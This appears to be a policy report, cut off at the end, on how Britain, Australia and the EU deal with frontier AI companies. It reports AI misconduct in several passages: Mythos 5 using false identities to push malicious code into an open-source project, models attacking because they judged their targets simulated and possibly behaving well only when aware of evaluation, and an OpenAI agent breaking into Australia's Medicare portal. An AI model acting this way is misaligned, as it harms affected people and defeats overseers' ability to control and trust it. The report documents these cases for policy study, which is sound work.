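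The institute got its present name on 14 February 2025. Ministers wanted it to focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament.

Parliament has given the institute no powers of its own, and ministers can reorganise it as they like. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such a change takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models.

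Parliament has also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In July 2026, the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked to meet the institute's staff. In a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, the committee's chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to offer a date, and had then picked one when MPs were away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne, 2026). The institute gave evidence in October, on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

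Some people who want a law on frontier AI would still keep the AI Security Institute out of enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten the AI Security Institute's status as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies may well show more to testers who cannot fine them. But the law could let a separate regulator demand a model and pass it to the testers, which would secure their access without giving them enforcement powers.

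### What Anthropic and OpenAI signed

Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with each company in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, signed both, with Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sam Altman for OpenAI. The terms in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) are mostly about using AI and building an industry around it:

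| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Continue research with AISI on models' capabilities and security risks, and work together to reduce the risks | Work together to understand and reduce risks, possibly through a new programme for sharing technical information and joint research with AISI |
| Adoption | Explore AI tools that help citizens find government information and services online | Look for uses in government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education technology |
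| Investment and the economy | Explore support for science, start-ups and the AI supply chain, and share data on how people use Anthropic's models | Explore a part for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, the government's chosen areas for data centres, and in research infrastructure |
| Legal force | Voluntary and not legally binding | Voluntary and not legally binding |

The published terms of the two memorandums don't require Anthropic or OpenAI to give the institute access to a model before its release. Anthropic agreed to continue a research collaboration, and OpenAI agreed to improve understanding of risks in ways that "may include" more work with the institute.

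The adoption terms led to a more concrete project. Anthropic reports that DSIT later chose it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which would start by helping people find work and training. Whitehall was already using OpenAI's models when the company signed its memorandum. OpenAI (2025) lists a chatbot that advises small businesses on government rules, and tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant. Both memoranda state that they do not affect future purchasing decisions, but the government was becoming a customer of companies whose models it also tested.

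The government presented testing and adoption as parts of one policy. DSIT (2025) announced the Anthropic agreement in the same press release as the institute's change of name, which it called a "reset". A separate agreement between Britain and the United States was more relevant to the later dispute. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two countries agreed to advance the partnership between their testing bodies, exchange staff and improve their understanding of the most advanced models.

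### The law that Britain promised

In early 2025 the British government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, partly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

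A year later, ministers were defending the existing arrangements. In a February transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. The main example he could think of was a set of conditions on automated decisions in a 2025 data law. Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but has nothing similar for AI. Narayan replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the institute assesses models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

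Narayan answered a question about legal powers by pointing to voluntary testing. The institute's testing partly makes up for the lack of those powers, because a company may fix a problem that the testers find. But if the company disagrees with the testers, nobody in Britain can make it delay a release.

In 2026 Narayan kept open the possibility of a law. He told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 23 September he wrote to the Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Two weeks later, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and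 which risks they should address.

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he compared the institute's task to that of the four factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. This is a good argument for hiring experts, but the comparison is awkward for the government because the 1833 act gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills, and the institute has no such right over AI companies.

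By November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out. The committee found ten gaps, including no statutory power to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It called the institute's work invaluable but said that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagreed about safety.

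This evidence gives little reason to blame the companies for the missing law. Ministers promised it before they signed either memorandum, and they did not cite the memoranda as a reason for delay. Breese's account suggests disagreement within the government, which lobbying may have encouraged but did not necessarily cause.

### Six weeks in autumn 2026

Narayan said in evidence on 8 July that the institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The Financial Times had found that Anthropic did let similar American organisations test the model.

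Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than an ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic restricted it to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity consortium. According to the company's announcement, only American organisations could use the model at first, and Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. The decision raised fears in Britain that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier AI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

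On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request to the models launched that week. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

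A senior American official gave Politico two reasons, which Stan (2026) quotes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The first was that "they're American companies", and the second was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

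The second reason makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their own systems before anyone else can use it to attack them. But Britain has systems to protect too, and while its testers wait, they know less about the threat than the Americans do.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so neither company explained how it had responded to the request. Politico treated the handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with that reading, but the company could instead have had its own reasons for starting with American customers.

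Politico described a request, not an order. But the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only three months earlier, and both companies knew it could go further than a request. Both also had more to lose from a quarrel with their home government than from disappointing the British one.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the institute early access. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), so the public explanations come mostly from Britain. According to the Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the change. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States, and gave some credit to a recent summit where King Charles had brought together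 ministers and technology executives.

Narayan confirmed the news on 12 October, the day of his speech, and said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. He was more careful when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last. He said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

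The arrangement had lasted at least seven weeks by early December. The Foreign Office stated on 3 December, in a written answer to a parliamentary question (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026), that the institute was continuing to test the world's most capable models before deployment.

### What the institute lost

The institute kept its funding, computers and hundred experts throughout the dispute, but they were of little use once it lost access to a model. Nobody in Britain had decided that the testing should stop, and restoring it required diplomacy with another government. This is strong evidence that outsiders can remove an important part of the institute's capacity.

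The damage depended on whether the model was on general sale. The institute also tests models after launch, so for a product that anyone can buy, the loss would mostly delay its work. That delay would still matter because it is much easier to persuade a company to fix a fault before millions of people are using the product. Mythos 5.1 was a worse case because Anthropic had not put it on general sale, so the testers could not get it as customers either.

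Reports of the request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and Google has agreed to pre-release reviews by the US government. Britain could not count on DeepMind to supply models if Washington objected.

A British law on access would have helped with some of these models. Parliament could ban the sale of a frontier model in Britain until the institute had tested it. OpenAI said in 2025 that Britain was one of its three largest markets for paid subscribers, so it would have had a good reason to comply. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had no British sales of that model to lose. If Washington had turned its request into an order, a company might also have had to choose between breaking American law and leaving the British market. The Commons committee, which favours statutory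 access, acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

Britain could bargain with the US government, though, and regained access in about six weeks. Many countries would have found it harder to be heard. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and its findings are useful to American officials and companies as well as British ones. That may have helped Narayan's case, although neither government has said so.

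### What the institute learned from its access

Without the companies' cooperation, Britain could have hired the same scientists, but they would have had to wait for each model's release. They would also have seen less of how developers work, since the institute says its partnerships give it privileged access to the companies' development approaches. The strongest argument for the arrangement is that it has produced knowledge the government could not easily have bought, including some findings that the companies probably did not welcome.

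The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing, found that safeguards were improving and that testers needed much longer than before to find a general way around a model's safety rules. But every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, and the level of protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*.

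In May 2026 the institute published results on cyberattacks showing that the length of the tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, more than a fivefold increase per year. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan (2026) cited these results in *Artificial intelligence update*, his statement to Parliament on 7 September. The companies have some reason to welcome them, because evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence that it is good at difficult technical work.

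Findings about how models behave are harder to use as advertising. In late July 2026 the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests and recorded 19 unauthorised actions across ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

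On 23 October, the institute published a study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and that its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

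If a model misbehaves in a test because it believes nobody in it is real, its developer can argue that the model would behave well in the real world. These results weaken that argument, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence.

Anthropic also examined the incident and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. It disagreed with the institute over why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated, in which case their good behaviour might not continue outside a test. A government without its own testers would have had little basis for disputing the developer's explanation.

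The study came out 11 days after Narayan announced that the institute had regained access. An institute afraid of losing access again might have waited or written something gentler. However, this is only one case, and outsiders cannot see what the institute chooses not to publish. The institute also had to explain its own conduct. It had given the models internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Narayan's statement listed the institute, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations that had reported incidents.

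The institute also has influence at the top of the British government. In late November its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November and called the institute "a global asset". He then proposed four principles for international talks: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. The checks might involve experts working inside the companies.

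In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. He asked whether the companies would really accept the prime minister's principles. Burnham said the principles drew on direct conversations with the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some of them had told him intervention was needed. He added that they should be the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

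## Australia before and after the Medicare portal breach

Australia, like Britain, promised binding rules on AI and then put them off. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and by November ministers were promising a regulator that could fine AI companies. Both companies were negotiating with the government during this period, so the order of events is some evidence of how much those negotiations affected policy.

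### What happened to the mandatory guardrails

In 2024 the Australian government issued a voluntary safety standard for businesses that use AI in high-risk ways. Public Spectrum described it as guidance for companies until mandatory rules arrived. Those "mandatory guardrails" were still under consideration in July 2025. The TGA's review of health law, *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), suggested they could help where existing laws had gaps.

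The Australian Government took a different approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, says that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks and that existing regulators stay responsible for their own fields. The government kept open the option of regulating more if it had to. Some reports treated the plan as a retreat, including Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) pointed out that the government had also scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts.

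The plan created an AI Safety Institute with a mostly advisory role. The institute tests models, monitors harms and helps existing regulators make sure companies obey the law. The plan gave it no power to demand a model, require a report or fine anyone, although iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* called it an industry watchdog.

The following April, the Australian Government (2026) repeated its preference for existing laws in response to a Senate inquiry. Those laws give regulators some power over AI. Later that month, the regulator of banks and insurers threatened to act against companies that managed AI risks badly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). But the regulator supervises businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

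### What OpenAI and Anthropic arranged

| Date | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic meets Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister; OpenAI tells officials it will open an Australian office | |
| November 2025 | OpenAI arranges a follow-up meeting with the industry department | |
| Early December 2025 | | National AI Plan relies on existing laws |
| 5 December 2025 | OpenAI launches OpenAI for Australia | |
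| 18 February 2026 | Anthropic's Dario Amodei meets Charlton in India, where OpenAI also has an appointment with him | |
| 23 March 2026 | | Expectations for data centres published |
| 1 April 2026 | Anthropic signs a memorandum with the government | |
| 19 June 2026 | OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | |
| 15 July 2026 | | Mandatory AI standards announced |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI reports the breach | |
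| 10 November 2026 | | AI safety regulator announced |

OpenAI for Australia was the first OpenAI for Countries programme in the Asia-Pacific. Its largest part was a memorandum with NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre operator, to develop an AI campus in Sydney. TelecomTV's *OpenAI teams up down under for sovereign AI* valued the project at A$7 billion. NEXTDC's stock-exchange notice, *Building the Next Generation of Sovereign AI infrastructure in Australia* (2025), contained no figure, and OpenAI said only that it intended to be an initial customer.

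OpenAI also promised to help train more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses. About a million of these were small-business customers of Commonwealth Bank, which would offer them the training, though it was unclear how many would take it.

The Australian government did not sign the NEXTDC memorandum, but OpenAI wanted ministers' public support. In emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law (DISR 2026), OpenAI gave officials advance notice of its Australian office and invited the industry minister, Tim Ayres, to comment. In December it sent officials draft announcements for an event with ministers.

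Anthropic's memorandum was with the government itself. Amodei and Ayres signed it on the day Amodei met the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. The memorandum (Australian Government, 2026) provides for technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute, much like Anthropic's later agreement with Singapore. It has no legal effect, promises Anthropic no special treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and does not require Anthropic to report incidents. Anthropic (2026) announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions at the same time.

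DISR's ministerial briefing, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), listed encouraging Anthropic's investment as the meeting's first aim and safety as one of the subjects for later collaboration. An agenda for a separate technical discussion included "reporting protocols" for a crisis affecting public safety, so officials had at least considered the problem that OpenAI would soon cause.

The government also gained from the negotiations, because Anthropic agreed to follow its proposed expectations for data centres. Officials had already discussed the expectations with the company when they asked in March how the memorandum could recognise them. The expectations were voluntary then, but in July Albanese said he would make them part of a mandatory framework.

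The public record contains less about what the companies asked for. According to the briefing, Anthropic wanted to discuss AI development and investment, but the next item on the list is blacked out. The department also withheld several pages of its February correspondence with OpenAI. Developers had an obvious interest in copyright policy, and the government had already ruled out an exception that would have let them mine Australian works for text and data.

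### Mandatory standards before the breach was known

Albanese announced the mandatory standards almost two months before OpenAI reported the breach. In his University of Sydney speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, he promised to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027. Large data centres would have to support new power generation and put at least as much energy into the grid as they used. Artists would control whether AI companies could train on their work, and at what price. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the standards.

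Information Age called this a "significant policy pivot". The New Daily (2026) reported that it followed months of pressure from the technology industry and from advocates worried about the speed of economic change. But the speech contained no plan to test frontier models or make companies report incidents. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, still regarded the standards as softer than mandatory guardrails. The Greens senator David Shoebridge told SBS that the Office of AI would have no statutory powers and amounted to "a single door in his office".

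Albanese's argument about bargaining was almost the reverse of Vernon's. He said Australia had leverage because AI needs its land and energy, but that it had to set the terms before companies built their data centres because it would be too late to "re-open negotiations" afterwards. This makes sense for rules about location and power supply, since a data centre is hard to move or redesign once it is running, but less so for model testing, which a government could require at any time.

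He also said that trying to legislate for every possible risk could cause Australia to miss out on investment altogether.

### The breach and the 92 days that followed

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal for the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

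Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government at least 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.

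The government's response was slow too. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. That was 92 days after the breach, and OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days.

Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and admitted that its models had accessed more than one government website without authorisation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response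 to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

### The powers ministers now want

Within a day of Albanese's first response, ministers were considering mandatory breach reporting as part of the 2027 legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November they went much further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that:

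- break mandatory safety and security rules;
- refuse independent checks of their models;
- fail to tell the government quickly about cybersecurity incidents.

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Unlike Britain's institute, it would be backed by a separate regulator that could punish companies for refusing to cooperate.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. One was to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", although he thought its direct effects were minor. He did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

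A reporting deadline would have addressed the 29 days or more that OpenAI waited after documenting the breach. It would have done less about the weeks before that, unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents. Independent checks might not have helped if they covered only models on sale, because this was an internal agent. The nine days inside the government are a separate problem. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were not designed for incidents like this one.

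The review recommended that the government work more closely with AI companies as well as regulate them. It called for the government to explore staff exchanges with them and keep encouraging them to do safety work in Australia, partly to increase the government's leverage. Exchanges could give the institute expertise it lacks, but they could also make it more dependent on the companies it tests. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people. Parliament has not yet legislated any of the new powers.

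### Whether partnership delayed regulation

The signed agreements cannot explain why the National AI Plan left out the guardrails. OpenAI announced its programme days after the plan was published, and Anthropic signed its memorandum four months later. But talks with the companies began before the plan was published and could have influenced it. The readable parts of the released emails do not show either company asking the government to drop the guardrails, but those parts are only a small portion of the record.

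There is better evidence that the government had its own economic reasons for holding back. Officials put investment first when they briefed ministers, and Albanese warned that too much legislation could drive investment away. The companies may still have influenced these decisions without asking for anything.

Relations with the United States may have mattered too. The National AI Plan mentions an agreement to develop a technology deal with Washington, and strict rules for American companies could have complicated that deal. The department blacked out the "sensitivities" in its briefing on Amodei, citing an exemption that protects international relations.

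The breach is fairly good evidence that courting AI companies does not stop a government from turning against them. Australia was still mindful of OpenAI's A$7 billion project when it proposed penalties, independent checks and possible criminal offences. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, treats the breach as strengthening a push that was already under way. That fits the July speech, which was nevertheless mostly about data centres and copyright. The government added reporting and model checks to its plans only after it learned of the breach.

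The companies' interest in Australia may still have delayed the guardrails, which might otherwise have become law by 2026. Even then, rules for high-risk uses might not have covered an internal agent that nobody in Australia was using. OpenAI had no memorandum with the government comparable to Anthropic's, so the breach does not show whether such an agreement would have produced an earlier warning.

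Dated drafts of the National AI Plan would be the most useful evidence. If officials removed the guardrails before the August 2025 meetings and cited productivity or investment, the government's own economic aims would be the more likely explanation. The companies' engagement with government would be more likely if officials dropped the guardrails in November because the companies objected. Notes of OpenAI's November meeting, the withheld February emails and the companies' responses to the 2024 proposals would also help.

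The 2027 bill is another chance to find out. If a company offers voluntary access in place of the independent checks, and later drafts weaken those checks, the meeting records should show whether the offer was the reason.

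## The European Union's AI Act and the companies it regulates

The European Union already has most of the powers that Australia's ministers promised in November 2026. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine frontier AI companies, demand documents from them and examine their models. Companies lobbied on the law from its early drafts and won several concessions, but the powers still took effect in August 2026. At that time, the Commission's AI Office, which uses these powers, had about 70 people working on compliance and AI safety.

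An EU law begins as a Commission proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each work out their amendments and then negotiate a common text. This process gives a company many places to apply pressure, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to trace a change in the law to any one company.

### OpenAI's lobbying on the early drafts

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have regulated AI mainly by use. It would have banned a few practices and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had many possible uses, did not fit this scheme well. In 2022 legislators considered treating some general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, which would have required their developers to do much more testing and documentation.

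*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses released documents to show that OpenAI sought weaker rules while publicly calling for stronger ones. In 2022, the company repeatedly argued that the Act should not include its general-purpose systems, according to *OpenAI Begged for AI Regulation and Then Lobbied to Water It Down* (Today's General Counsel, 2023). *OpenAI lobbied in the EU for the relaxation of regulation* (Mezha, 2023) reports that several of OpenAI's proposed amendments reached the "final text", which was the Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 and still had to be negotiated with the Council.

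The Parliament's position created separate duties for "foundation models", its term for large models that can serve many purposes, instead of classifying general-purpose models as high-risk. Developers such as OpenAI would have to assess risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training.

The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but weaker evidence that it changed the outcome. Microsoft and Google had also pressed for lighter duties on developers. The case for lighter duties was also reasonable on its merits, since the same model might draft birthday messages in one office and screen job applicants in another. Meanwhile, the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, made legislators more eager to regulate the models themselves.

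In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. IBM had made the same threat in India, where it risked little by leaving. The EU, however, was one of OpenAI's richest potential markets, so few people in Brussels had reason to believe Altman's threat.

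### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

By the autumn of 2023 the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text, and binding rules for the most capable models looked likely. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such rules. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI, while developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct and publish information about what each model could do, with no penalties at first.

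Two European start-ups had been arguing for something similar. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, a Paris company founded that year, said the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, argued publicly against strict rules. France's public investment bank had also invested in Mistral. In Germany, Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, opposed regulating general-purpose models. That month his company announced about $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch and SAP.

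The deal negotiators reached in December kept the binding rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must also test the models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

France, Germany and Italy did better on the details. The Act exempts many open-source models from some of the paperwork and gives a code of practice a large role in showing compliance. It also presumes systemic risk only where training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating that total is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion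 parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold, and doubling the parameters would put it well over. Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had released a model close to that size.

The personal and financial ties make it quite likely that Mistral influenced the French position. But France and Germany both wanted an AI industry of their own, and might have resisted the rules without prompting. Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted lighter rules that would also have helped OpenAI and Google, unlike Brazil's computer makers, who had lobbied their government to keep IBM out of their market. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. This annoyed some members of Parliament, who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative to American companies.

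### Who wrote and signed the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to the code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, and around 1,000 participants commented on it. Model providers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which gave them more direct access than most civil-society groups had.

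Companies wanted a shorter code with no requirements beyond those in the Act, and the US government also objected to the drafts. In March 2025 the drafters said that feedback had led to "substantial changes", according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights largely optional, and several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The drafters were due to finish by 2 May but published the final code on 10 July.

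It is hard to tell how much of this the companies caused. Many participants asked for simplification, and the drafters did not say who had requested each change. The workshops are evidence of privileged access, which is a reason to suspect influence, but drafters could also have learned useful details there about how developers test models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the law but has to show its compliance another way. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Signing was therefore partly a commercial decision, and the number of signatures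 does not reliably show how demanding the code is.

### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's Mensch, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They complained that EU rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause, and the duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August amid heavy criticism from parts of the industry, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported.

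In November 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed delaying other parts of the Act in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the length of the proposed delay for high-risk systems depended on when technical standards were ready. The version that became law in July 2026 has fixed dates, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out:

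| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

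Industry got a delay of 12 to 16 months in the rules on high-risk systems, but not the pause it wanted for general-purpose models. Frontier AI companies benefited mainly through their customers, who had longer to use the models in hiring or lending before the new duties applied.

Business pressure probably contributed to the delay. The chief executives asked for it openly, and worries about competitiveness had already slowed the Act's implementation, according to a New York Times investigation that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. But the standards were also unfinished, which made it hard for companies to prove that they complied. National governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their point of contact for supervision, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese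 business outlet Yicai. The Commission might well have had to delay these rules even if no company had asked.

### Do overlapping rules hold up deployment?

The companies' complaint about overlap has some basis. A business that puts AI into a medical device may have to satisfy the rules for medical devices, the AI Act and data protection law, and pay for a separate assessment under each. The burden is heaviest for small companies because they have fewer lawyers. But relaxing the AI Act would not have removed the obstacles that led Apple and Meta to hold back AI features in Europe in 2024. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and Meta's delay followed a request from a data protection regulator.

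ChatGPT now falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as well as the AI Act, because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk also describes, replies that the two laws cover different things. The Digital Services Act deals with risks from how people use ChatGPT, including those to elections and minors, and does not regulate how OpenAI builds or trains the model. She thinks the two enforcement teams should connect their risk assessments. OpenAI could then use some of the same documents for both, which would address part of the complaint without repealing any rules.

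Overlap between EU laws can also help regulators act sooner. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The Commission used the Digital Services Act because its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act would not begin for another seven months.

### What the AI Office may demand

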